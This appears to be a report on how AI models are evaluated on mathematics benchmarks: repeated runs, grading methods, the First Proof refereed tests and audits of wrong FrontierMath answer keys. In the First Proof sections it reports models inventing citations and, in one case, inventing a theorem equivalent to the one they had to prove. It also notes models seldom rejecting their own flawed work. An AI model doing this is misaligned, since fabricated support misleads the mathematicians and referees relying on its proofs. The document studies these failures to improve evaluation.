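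A larger *k* is useful when something can pick out the correct answer. A program that checks Lean proofs can do this, so a model that proves a theorem once in 100 runs is still worth running if the runs are cheap enough. Without such a check, a mathematician could have 100 different answers and no idea which to believe. Chen and colleagues tested a model on programming problems, and it solved 37.7% with one attempt per problem. With 100 attempts, it produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of the problems. When they kept only the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%.

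Running a model many times also helps show which problems are within its reach. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath's first three tiers 32 times. It solved 29% of the problems in an average run and 46% at least once across all 32. The second run added about 5 points to the share solved at least once, but going from 16 runs to 32 added only 1.5. Epoch AI then ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them. Epoch AI concluded that more runs would probably not take GPT-5 past 50%.

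That experiment can't prove a problem is impossible for a model. If a solution needs ten steps and the model has an even chance of getting each one right, it will succeed about once in 1,000 runs. A later model that gets each step right 90% of the time would solve it in about a third of its runs. Epoch AI therefore suggests looking at where a new model's gains come from. Gains on problems that earlier models sometimes solved show better reliability, while gains on problems no model had solved are stronger evidence of new ability.

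Repeated runs can sometimes substitute for a more expensive model. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 solved 38% of Tier 4 problems at least once in ten runs, matching GPT-5.4 Pro's score. Someone without the answer key would still have had to work out which of the ten answers to each problem was correct.

For a user who needs a dependable model, the chance that every run is correct matters more than the chance that at least one is. If a model is right in 17 of 20 runs, three of those runs picked at random will all be correct only about 60% of the time.

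An average over many runs can also hide how a model's correct answers are spread across the problems. *Riemann-Bench* gave each model 100 runs at each of its 25 problems, and the best models averaged 6%. A model could get that score by always solving one problem and solving another half the time, or by solving each problem in 6 of its 100 runs. Publishing the number of correct runs for each problem would distinguish these cases without revealing the questions.

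### Why o3 had two scores

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 with a FrontierMath score of 25.2%, which the model achieved using far more computing power than an ordinary user would get. BusinessGhana quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying that the model passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning it did a lot of computing while answering. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3* that Epoch AI published its own score for the released model, about 10%, on 18 April.

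Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold or more computing power, or that the gap may have come from the problems themselves. OpenAI had tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. The change of problems cannot explain the whole gap, because the released model solved only about 10% of the 290, or 29 problems. Even if all 29 were among the original 180, it would have scored only 16% on those.

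OpenAI's explanation was that it had changed the model. Candid.Technology reports that Wenda Zhou, of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the released version for practical use, speed and cost. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the earlier version on its own reasoning benchmark, also said the public o3 was a different model.

There was a similar gap for o3-mini, a smaller model, but a change of model is a less convincing explanation for it. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's score of 32%, obtained at high effort and with a Python tool, to Epoch AI's 11%. Epoch AI again suggested that the scaffold, the computing power or the choice of problems might explain the difference, and added that it didn't fully know OpenAI's methods.

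Glazer pointed out that both of OpenAI's announcements had also included a lower score, of 10% or less. OpenAI had therefore published a figure close to what Epoch AI later found, though the higher one got the attention. Glazer didn't know how OpenAI had produced the higher scores, but suggested that it might have combined extra computing and tools with a majority vote among several answers. He had read o3-mini's extremely long written reasoning from the high-scoring run and thought the model did "a pretty good job" of catching its own mistakes.

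Both o3 scores can be accurate, since the higher one is for an early version run with a lot of compute and the lower one is for the version released to the public. But outsiders could not reproduce the higher score, because they had neither the December model nor a full description of how OpenAI had run it.

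## Grading answers, proofs and reasoning

A score also depends on what the grader looks at. Evaluators mostly use four methods:

| Method | Cost | Typical error | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program compares the final answer with the answer key | Almost nothing | Marking a right answer wrong because the key is wrong or the question ambiguous | The argument |
| A language model compares the final answer with the key | One short model call per answer | Accepting a near miss, or rejecting a correct formula in an unfamiliar form | The argument |
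| Experts read the proof | Days of specialists' time | Missing a subtle gap, or disagreeing about how serious a gap is | Whether the model would succeed again, since experts can read only a few runs |
| A proof checker such as Lean verifies the proof | No referees for the steps, but the model must write out far more detail | Accepting a correct proof of the wrong statement | Whether the proof is new, readable or properly credited |

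A language model is most useful for comparing answers that are formulas. For example, nⁿ⁻² and nⁿ/n² are equal, but a program that compared them as text would mark one of them wrong.

### Right answers from wrong arguments

If every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, and no three lines cross at the same place inside the circle, two points give 2 regions, three give 4, four give 8 and five give 16. Someone who concludes that the number doubles with each new point would get full marks for their answer to a question about five points, even though the rule is false, because six points give 31 regions.

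A guessed rule can also be true. The numbers of trees on one to five labelled points are 1, 1, 3, 16 and 125, and a model that infers the formula nⁿ⁻² from them will get 262,144 for eight points without any argument for why the formula holds. That is enough for someone who needs only the number, but it gives a mathematician no argument to adapt to another problem.

IMProofBench, a private benchmark from a team based mainly at ETH Zurich, measures both abilities. Each problem asks for a proof, which mathematicians grade, and has sub-questions with final answers, which a program grades. In the team's first results, in 2025, the best model on the sub-questions got 52% of them right. A different model did best on the proofs, giving a completely correct one for 22% of the problems. Because the models and tasks differ, the gap is only a rough sign of how much easier it is to find an answer than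 to prove it.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Evaluators can also ask mathematicians to describe how a model reasons instead of grading it. In 2025, Epoch AI had 14 mathematicians study 29 records of o3-mini's reasoning on FrontierMath problems. OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark, supplied the records. The mathematicians found that the reasoning drew on extensive mathematical knowledge and did not simply recite solutions. But it often relied on informal guesses with no attempt to prove them, and it showed little originality.

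In October 2025, Epoch AI published a similar report, paid for by Google, on Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model. Epoch AI ran the model on benchmark problems and asked two mathematicians to try it as a research assistant. They found it useful on the whole, but it sometimes cited papers that did not exist or did not contain the result attributed to them.

Both models are now old, and the studies were too small to show how often either one reasoned well. But they identified two faults, skipping the proof of a key step and citing unreliable sources, and referees were still complaining about both in 2026.

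### What a proof checker leaves open

Even when Lean has checked every step of a proof, somebody still has to check that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem.

Suppose someone carelessly translates the tree formula into Lean as a statement about every whole number *n* from 0 upwards. In Lean, subtracting 2 from the natural number 0 gives 0, so for *n* = 0 the formula becomes 0⁰, which Lean takes to be 1. But under the usual definition a tree has at least one point, so the correct count is 0. A model could use this case to "disprove" a standard textbook theorem, and Lean would accept the disproof.

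*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists other ways a translation can go wrong. It can add an assumption, leave out a case or weaken the conclusion. A Lean file can also compile with placeholders where parts of the proof should be.

A benchmark such as FrontierMath Erdős fixes its Lean statements in advance, so experts need to check each one only once. Checking is a bigger problem when a developer supplies the statements together with the proofs. Four days after OpenAI released its results on 372 open problems, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

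### The first batch of First Proof

First Proof's first batch, in February 2026, had no formal grading. Anyone could try the ten problems for about a week, and mathematicians discussed the results on a message board.

OpenAI published its attempts at all ten problems. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company concluded after hearing from experts that at least five were probably correct. One proof it had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

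The attempts were not fully autonomous either. In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, siliconreckoner quotes OpenAI as saying that its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising earlier. First Proof's rules did not allow human mathematical input, but the organisers could not enforce them because the participants ran the models themselves.

Nobody produced a definitive score. Moskowitz, in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, reports that AI systems together solved at least six of the problems, while Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* puts the number at perhaps eight. Some of the solutions were almost impossible to check.

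Expert reading made a similar difference with a later collection of open problems in combinatorics. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent the collection's creators proposed solutions to 21 of the problems. The creators considered ten of the solutions genuine.

### How First Proof ran the second batch

For the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves and recruited referees. They again used solved but unpublished problems, and this time had one outside expert check each human proof.

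The contributors also tried their problems on several models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. None of these models solved any of the final ten. Two other candidate problems were excluded because their answers followed quickly from published results. The contributors could not try ChatGPT 5.5 Pro because using it meant letting the provider keep their data. Three of the four systems in the test later relied on that model.

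Because Abouzaid and colleagues tested only publicly available models, they had to leave out Google's Aletheia, which is designed for mathematics, and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, as Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, explains. The four systems were:

- ProofCouncil, from the IMProofBench team, which used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with advice from other models
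- the UCLA Moonshot Harness, also built on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro
- ChatGPT 5.5 Pro itself, with one prompt per problem and the highest reasoning effort
- Momus, from Princeton, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro

Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return its solutions, with no human help and no limit on tokens. The organisers replaced the systems' names with random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, before giving the solutions to the referees at Harvard.

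The referees were told to put correctness first, and chose one of four grades:

- **Essentially flawless:** any remaining objections concern style.
- **Minor revisions:** the solution has a few errors that are easy to correct, or poor citations.
- **Major revisions:** the strategy may work, but repairing the proof would take significant effort.
- **Reject:** the strategy cannot clearly be saved.

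The first two counted as a pass. When referees were unsure whether a mathematical gap was minor or major, the organisers asked them whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction. The organisers also said that a correct and comprehensible proof should never get less than "minor revisions", even if its writing or citations were bad.

### The ten problems and their results

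An editorial board used the referees' recommendations to reach these verdicts:

| Problem | Human effort, as described by contributors | ProofCouncil | UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Several days | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Possibly years, but quick for someone who knows the author's earlier proof | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
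| 3. Discrete probability | No time given | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | Two weeks, part-time | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5. Stochastic differential equations | 4–5 weeks | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | 4–5 months | No output | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | A few hours | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
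| 8. Matroids and tropical geometry | No time given | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | No time given | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | 2–3 weeks for a strong doctoral student | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |
| **Passed** | | **6** | **5** | **5** | **1** |

Of the 39 solutions, 5 were essentially flawless, 12 needed minor revisions, 3 needed major revisions and 19 were rejected. Seven problems had at least one passing solution, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this result combines all the systems and that no single system scored 70%.

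Technical failures affected two of the scores. ProofCouncil returned nothing for Problem 6 because of repeated errors on OpenAI's servers. Abouzaid and colleagues thought it would plausibly have passed, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed and ProofCouncil had done at least as well as that model on every other problem. *ProofCouncil* (2026), the developers' own account, leaves the problem out of its analysis. ProofCouncil's score could therefore be given as six out of ten, six out of nine or a probable seven out of ten. At least four of Momus's model calls showed signs of a fault, so its single pass may underestimate its ability.

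The time people had needed to solve a problem did not reliably predict whether the systems could solve it. Two systems solved the lattice problem, which had taken its contributors months, but none made substantial progress on the metric geometry problem, which had taken two weeks of part-time work. Lauren Williams told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from the existing literature. Johannes Schmitt, of the ProofCouncil team, thought the systems had missed one unexpected idea on some of these problems, and had the right approach on others but could not complete the details.

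Several of the rejected solutions would have passed a test that graded only the final answer. Problem 5 was to determine whether a random process has at most one long-run equilibrium. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro correctly answered that it does, but its proof treated a result that holds "almost everywhere" as if it held everywhere, an error a non-expert could easily miss. On Problem 8, three systems argued for the correct answer, yes, but none proved it.

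The referees could also credit answers that no answer key would have contained. Problem 3 asks for which probabilities *p* an inequality about weighted coin tosses always holds. The contributors had proved it only for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved it for other values, including 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and showed that it fails for every *p* between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. Neither solution answers the question completely, but all three referees passed ProofCouncil's and considered part of it new. On Problem 9, the three passing solutions described the same numbers in different ways, all correct.

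### Where the referees disagreed

The referees mostly agreed about whether a solution should pass. According to Jiang and colleagues' table of every recommendation, the referees gave different grades to nine of the 39 solutions, but only one of these disagreements was over whether the solution should pass. Two referees wanted minor revisions to UCLA's solution to Problem 7, the third wanted major ones, and the editors passed it.

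The exact grade was less reliable. On Problem 7, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Momus received the same mix of recommendations, one "essentially flawless" and two "minor revisions", but the editors rated ChatGPT's solution essentially flawless and asked for minor revisions to Momus's. On Problem 8, two of ProofCouncil's three referees recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the solution after the referees debated it. They thought the missing step was probably true and spent a long time trying to prove it.

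This level of agreement may be somewhat misleading. Many of the rejected solutions were obviously bad, including several attempts by Momus to prove false statements. The referees also worked in the same building and could ask one another mathematical questions, though they were told to make their own judgments. Two referees who agree may also have missed the same error. One referee who found no mathematical fault in UCLA's solution to Problem 6 warned that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

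Mohammed Abouzaid told Moskowitz that one of the main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions". The systems tended to explain routine steps at length and difficult ones only briefly, sometimes with just a reference to "standard arguments". A referee could therefore read several pages of correct algebra before reaching the claim that the proof depended on.

### What the referees said about citations

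Most recommendations for minor revisions were due to problems with citations. In Jiang and colleagues' table, 17 of the 28 concerned citations in a proof whose mathematics was correct, and the other 11 concerned a mathematical error or gap.

The prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro asked for "careful citations", but on Problem 1 referees criticised both its solution and UCLA's for omitting closely related work by Dan Turetsky. They could not tell whether the systems had used his papers, but the overlap made it seem likely. On Problem 2, the solutions closely followed the contributor's earlier paper. UCLA's solution cited two older works but not that paper, and one referee called it "pretty shocking that mine is not" cited.

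ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 2 passed the test, although Abouzaid and colleagues thought a journal would probably have rejected it immediately for its missing attribution. The grading rule was reasonable for measuring whether a system can prove theorems, but a pass did not mean that a mathematician could publish the result as it stood.

False citations were more serious, because they could hide a gap in a proof. On Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem that was essentially the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author. It then deduced the answer in a few lines. On Problem 10, Momus made up a definition and cited a paper that predated the general concept. Experts in these fields could recognise such inventions quickly, but other readers would have had to look up the papers.

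### What the second batch cost, and who paid

ProofCouncil's run cost $3,186, UCLA's $4,799 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's $117. Momus's cost about $1,014, an estimate based on its token use.

UCLA's system passed the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro but cost 41 times as much. ProofCouncil passed two problems that ChatGPT failed, at a cost of $712 for Problem 3 and $313 for Problem 5. Abouzaid and colleagues concluded that academic teams can improve on a base model at a substantial cost, but most of the evidence for this comes from ProofCouncil.

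These figures leave out the referees, who each received what the organisers called modest research funding. First Proof requested donations from companies whose systems it was considering testing, and unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI paid part of the cost of creating and grading the problems. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI for Math Fund also provided support. The editors and directors took no payment from the companies' donations.

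OpenAI donated to a test of its own model. Hiding the systems' names from the referees gave some protection against favouritism. First Proof also published the solutions, the referee reports and the editors' reasoning, so other mathematicians can check the verdicts.

### Language models as referees

Because expert refereeing is slow, researchers are also testing language models as graders of proofs. One prompt in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) gives the model the problem, a correct solution and a marking scheme worth up to seven points. A prompt in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tells the grader to accept any valid method, even one that differs from the reference solution, and to locate the first error or unjustified leap.

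A proof's grade depends on how strict the grading instructions are. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses one policy for olympiad solutions and a more lenient one for First Proof's problems. Under the olympiad policy, a missing argument is a substantial flaw if it is needed and not routine. Under the First Proof policy, such a gap is minor if the solution states the missing claim and outlines a sensible way to prove it, unless the grader finds a reason that the outlined approach would fail.

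The human referees in the second batch were stricter than the lenient policy. All three who read ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to Problem 10 asked for major revisions because it had not proved its central lemmas, although one of them found the rest of the strategy coherent. A similar solution might pass under the lenient policy. Reports of scores from model graders therefore need to include the exact instructions the graders were given.

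Jiang and colleagues, some of whom had built the UCLA system, tried a newer system called Ansatz on the second batch in September. Ansatz's own model-based checker accepted complete proofs of nine problems, and the team counted a partial result on Problem 3 as a tenth pass. No expert panel refereed these proofs, so the ten passes are not comparable with ProofCouncil's six. The human solutions had also been public since June, though Ansatz could not search the web.

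The same team found that models were poor at checking their own work. In one version of the system, the agents reviewed their own intermediate results and rejected only 3 of 831. A fresh model then rechecked 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20, which meant that one problem no longer counted as solved. The team had not chosen all 206 at random, so 20 in 206 is not an exact error rate.

A second model can also be wrong, so the most useful comparison is with human graders on the same proofs. The data released with *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) include verdicts on each submission from both humans and three Claude and GPT models.

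### The third batch, October 2026

First Proof repeated the test in October with newer models and ten new problems. About 30 experts scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately instead of giving a single grade, which could hide bad citations. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution needed at least 0.5 to count as correct. A system that submitted nothing scored zero, so leaving a problem blank was better than submitting a bad proof.

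First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the systems and their base models, and Jiang and colleagues give the number that each got right:

| System | Main models | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Used alone | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

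Every problem had at least one correct solution. First Proof reports that ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and Astra's cost $36, both less than in June. MerLean used Astra too but solved fewer problems than Astra did alone, so extra software around a model can also make it perform worse.

Siege submitted solutions to only five of the ten problems, and three were correct. Its score of three out of ten therefore understates how reliable its submitted proofs were. Humanize submitted wrong proofs at a total cost of about $2,000.

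According to First Proof, both ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model solved two more problems than in the second batch. For ProofCouncil, this is true only if Problem 6 counts as solved in June. The two batches also had different problems, page limits and scoring rules, so the increase is only a rough measure of progress.

The newer models still had some of the weaknesses that readers found in 2025. Referees thought citations had improved substantially but judged them adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition, even though nearly all of them were correct.

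## Finding errors in the problems and their answers

A program that compares a model's answer with the answer key is reliable only if the key is right. In 2026, Epoch AI found errors in 147 of the 350 FrontierMath problems.

### The audit of FrontierMath

On 11 May, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It thought most of the flags were valid, and promised new scores once people had thoroughly reviewed the problems. It released the corrected set, version 2, on 12 June. The Epoch AI changelog lists these changes:

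| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems before the audit | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% | 42% |

A third of 350 is about 117, so even if every flag in May was valid, Epoch AI had found about 30 more faulty problems by June.

Epoch AI's earlier estimates were far lower. At the launch in 2024, it asked reviewers to recheck a random sample of problems and estimated that about one problem in 20 had errors. In October 2025, it gave the launch estimate as 7% and knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems.

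An unlucky sample is unlikely to explain the difference. If 42% of problems had errors and reviewers caught all of them, a random sample of 20 would include at most one flawed problem only about once in 3,500 tries. The two reviews may have counted different things, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors from the audit "small but critical", and a reviewer in 2024 might have let some of them pass. Most likely, though, the first reviewers missed many errors, because solving one of these problems from scratch can take days and it is easier to read someone else's solution and find it convincing.

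Epoch AI's low estimate of the error rate also affected its conclusions about the models. In October 2025, it guessed that the models of the day could solve at most 70% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3, however many times it ran them. It set aside another 10% as faulty and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably too hard. But 43% of the problems in those tiers had errors, and subtracting 43% instead of 10% leaves nothing. Models could solve some of the faulty problems anyway, so the true figure isn't zero, but the 20% estimate had little support.

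### What kinds of error there were

Epoch AI's earlier estimate covered fatally ambiguous statements, wrong answer keys and faults in the scripts that check answers. The changelog for version 2 doesn't give separate counts for these three kinds of error. Some repairs that Epoch AI made in January 2026 illustrate such errors.

One Tier 4 problem had a faulty grader. Epoch AI regraded the models' saved answers and found that five configurations of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had been right. Another problem had a faulty statement, so the models had answered the wrong question and had to be run again. Epoch AI reran only those that had scored above 10% on the tier, which saved money but gave weaker models no chance to solve the corrected problem.

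Epoch AI also found a mistake in the statement of one of its public sample problems. Several models had given 281718171540, the correct answer to the question as written, but the answer key was for the question the contributor had meant to ask.

Ambiguity can be harder to spot than a misprint. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a physics question from Humanity's Last Exam about how many times a material can be loaded before it breaks. The answer depends on a maximum number of cycles that the question doesn't state. The answer key is based on 10⁷, but 10⁶ is just as standard, so a model can reason correctly and still be marked wrong. The researchers closely reviewed 99 physics questions and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

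### How much the corrections changed the scores

All scores rose on version 2, while the models' ranking stayed similar. GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score went from about 35% (17 of 48 private problems) to 73% (30 of 41).

Removing problems explains only a small part of this rise. Even if GPT-5.5 had solved none of the seven problems that Epoch AI removed, its 17 correct answers would have given it a score of 41% on the shorter test. The rest of the rise comes from 13 more solved problems, which must be either problems that Epoch AI repaired or unchanged problems that the model solved in a new run.

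Epoch AI repaired only 12 Tier 4 problems, so even if GPT-5.5 had failed all 12 before and solved all 12 afterwards, it must also have solved at least one unchanged problem that it had previously failed. A more realistic guess is that it solved about three-quarters of the repaired problems, or nine, and gained the other four on the 29 unchanged problems in the fresh run. Luck or different settings could easily explain those four. On this estimate, the repairs explain most of the rise.

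The old test therefore made the model look much weaker than it was. A model that solved every sound problem would have scored only about 60% on the original Tier 4 if it got no credit for the faulty ones.

### Why wrong keys collect among a model's failures

A formula gives the share of wrong keys among the problems that a model appears to fail. Let *e* be the share of submitted problems with a wrong key, and *s* the share of sound problems that the model solves. If the model never happens to match a wrong key, it appears to fail all of *e*, and it really fails (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*) of the total. The share of wrong keys among its apparent failures is therefore

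*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*))

If 10% of the answer keys are wrong, and the model never matches a wrong key but solves 80% of the other problems, then wrong keys account for 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.18), or 36%, of the answers marked incorrect.

Tier 4 is a rough test of this, because its contributors earned their reward only if o4-mini failed. The formula suggests a higher error rate in Tier 4 than in the other tiers, but 19 of its 50 problems (38%) had errors, compared with 128 of 300 (43%) in the others. With only 50 problems, luck typically moves the Tier 4 figure by about 7 points, so Tier 4 wasn't clearly better. Still, there is no sign that the payment scheme made it worse.

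Perhaps o4-mini was too weak for the filter to have much effect. If o4-mini could solve only 20% of the sound drafts, the filter would raise the share of wrong answer keys from 10% to 12%. Tier 4 contributors also had to supply scripts that computed their answers, which may have caught some mistakes. The errors that remained were harder to repair than those in the other tiers. Epoch AI removed seven of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 but only five of the 128 in the other tiers.

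Medical questions show the effect more clearly. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a model audited 107 questions that twelve models had all missed and 60 that all twelve had solved. After a second review, 65 of the missed questions were still flagged, and none of the solved ones were. Only 18 of the 65 had a plainly wrong answer key. Another 22 had an equally defensible alternative answer, 24 were ambiguous or flawed in some other way, and one was out of date.

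The one private Tier 4 problem that GPT-6 Astra missed may have a wrong answer key too. If 2% of the keys were still wrong and Astra could solve 98% of the sound problems, a failure would be about as likely to come from a wrong key as from the model's mistake. As of early December, the Epoch AI changelog listed no corrections since June. Someone should recheck the problem before treating the miss as evidence of the model's limits.

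### The Leipzig audit

At Leipzig, the contributors read one another's questions, and Stump and colleagues added two more checks. After the workshop, a language model reviewed every submission for typos, inconsistencies, missing content and faulty reasoning. Later, the contributors revisited any of their own questions that no model had solved by the end of Stage 3.

The model's review flagged 16 possible mathematical issues, and the organisers emailed the authors about them. The authors revised 12 question statements, mostly in minor ways, and three questions were dropped. Later, during Stages 2 and 3, authors corrected four more answers. Three of the new answers matched those GPT-5.5 Pro had given, and the fourth differed.

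These numbers are much lower than FrontierMath's, but the two sets are not directly comparable. The 16 flags exclude an unstated number of mistakes that Leipzig contributors had already fixed while writing up their solutions and reading one another's work. The Leipzig questions are also public, so any mathematician can report a mistake in a statement, while outsiders can't check Epoch AI's corrections in the same way.

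### Using a model to correct its own test

Changing three answers to match GPT-5.5 Pro's could have added at most three questions to its Stage 3 total of 88. Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Think solved 56, so the corrections did not decide which model came first. The corrections may also all have been right, since the authors made them after rechecking their own mathematics.

The choice of which answers to recheck is still biased. An author has a reason to check the answer key when a strong model's answer differs from it, but nobody notices a mistake that the model shares with the author. If only a weaker model has found the right answer, people may dismiss its answer as another error. A model used to audit a test can therefore gain marks when the errors it finds are corrected, while keeping the marks it gets from errors it shares with the key.

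Comparing answers from several models helps find errors in an answer key. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran twelve models from three developers on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. The researchers could settle 63 of these cases. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' shared answer was right in 61.

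But checking only the questions where all twelve models disagreed with the answer key would have missed 60% of the known errors. Experts had already corrected the keys to 85 of these questions, and all twelve models had disagreed with the old key on only 34 of them.

Agreement between models can also be misleading. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight candidate answers to each of many medical questions. When all eight agreed, they were wrong 13% to 22% of the time on three sets of questions, and 79% of the time on a harder set. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reports a similar problem with questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have done so about 26% of the time.

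These were multiple-choice questions, where wrong answers can easily coincide. When the answer is a 12-digit number, two models are very unlikely to reach the same wrong one by chance, but they could both forget the same special case or misread a word in the same way. If they agree on an answer that differs from the key, that is a good reason to recheck the key but not enough to replace it.

### Making the audit fairer

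The medical audit in *From Small to Large* had several useful safeguards. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, was not given the other models' answers or told which questions they had missed. It chose its own answer before rating the published answer key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, then checked all 136 flags and rejected 11. Removing all the flagged questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and barely changed their ranking.

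Telling a reviewer to argue the other side may not be enough. In *Unanimously Wrong*, a devil's-advocate instruction reversed none of 746 unanimous votes. Showing the models evidence against their answer reversed 14% to 27% of the wrong votes, depending on the question set, and only 3% to 6% of the correct ones.

A small case that anyone can work out by hand is often good evidence in mathematics. Suppose the tree-counting question leaves out the word "labelled", and a model answers 23 instead of 262,144. For four points, the contributor's method gives 16 trees and the model's gives two, a line and a star. Drawing the trees shows that both methods count correctly and that the question needs the word "labelled".

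People still need to make the final decision about whether a problem is flawed, because models raise false alarms. Stanford University (2025) describes a method by Koyejo and Truong that flags questions that unusually many models fail, then has a language model explain what might be wrong with them. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the flagged questions had real flaws, so about one flag in six was mistaken.

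Evaluators should also check some questions that nobody has flagged. *SALUS* (2026) reviewed a random 200 of the 1,534 tasks in a set of database questions and found errors in 68. When the maintainers later updated the set, they left 47 of those 68 unchanged. Evaluators can use a random sample to estimate how many errors remain in the whole set, which they cannot do with a list of corrections.

Epoch AI now also reviews other organisations' tests. Stewart (2026) announced these Benchmark Reviews in *The Epoch Brief* in October as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. An outside reviewer of FrontierMath would need access to its private problems.

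### What a wrong key can reveal about training

Old answer keys with errors can help show whether a model has trained on the answers. A model that has memorised the key will repeat the contributor's mistake, while there is no particular reason to expect that mistake from a model that works the problem out itself.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had the solutions to most of the private problems before the audit, including 237 of the 290 in Tiers 1 to 3. Where those solutions contained a wrong answer, Epoch AI could count how often OpenAI's models had given the same answer. Any solver might make some of these mistakes, so Epoch AI should compare that count with the count for other developers' models, and with the results of OpenAI's models on the problems whose solutions OpenAI never received.

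GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score more than doubled after the corrections, which suggests that it had not simply memorised the old answer keys. If it had, its score should have been high before the corrections and lower afterwards.

### A checking procedure

An evaluator could combine these methods in the following order:

1. Before testing any model, ask a second specialist to solve each problem without seeing the key. If that costs too much, do it for a random sample and publish the error rate.
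2. Save a dated copy of every statement, key and grading script, and keep all the models' answers.
3. Run models from several developers. Pick out the problems that no model solved and those where strong models repeatedly give the same answer against the key. Add a random sample of the rest, including problems that the models appeared to solve.
4. Shuffle these together and give them to an auditor, human or AI, who works out an answer before seeing the key. If the auditor is a model, use one that is not competing in the test, or at least use models from more than one developer.
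5. Send each objection to the contributor and an independent expert, with the argument and any small cases but without the name of the model that raised it.
6. Correct the problem, remove it or leave it alone. If the experts cannot agree, put it in a separate disputed set, as in *HLE-Verified* (2026), a checked and revised version of Humanity's Last Exam.
7. If only the key or the grading script was wrong, grade the saved answers again. If the statement was wrong, run every model again, including the weak ones.
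8. Publish the number of errors of each kind, how many keys changed to match each model's answer, and the scores before and after. Also give each model's score on the unchanged problems, so that readers can separate the effect of the corrections from the effect of a new run.

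## What expert problems show that standard benchmarks do not

By September 2026, GPQA Diamond, a widely used multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, was no longer much help in choosing between the leading models. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it listed six models' scores on the test, and all of them fell between 92.6% and 96.0%. Problems that mathematicians had written or chosen separated the same models more clearly:

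| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 96.0% | 94.6% | 93.7% | 92.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | Not listed | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (version 2) | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

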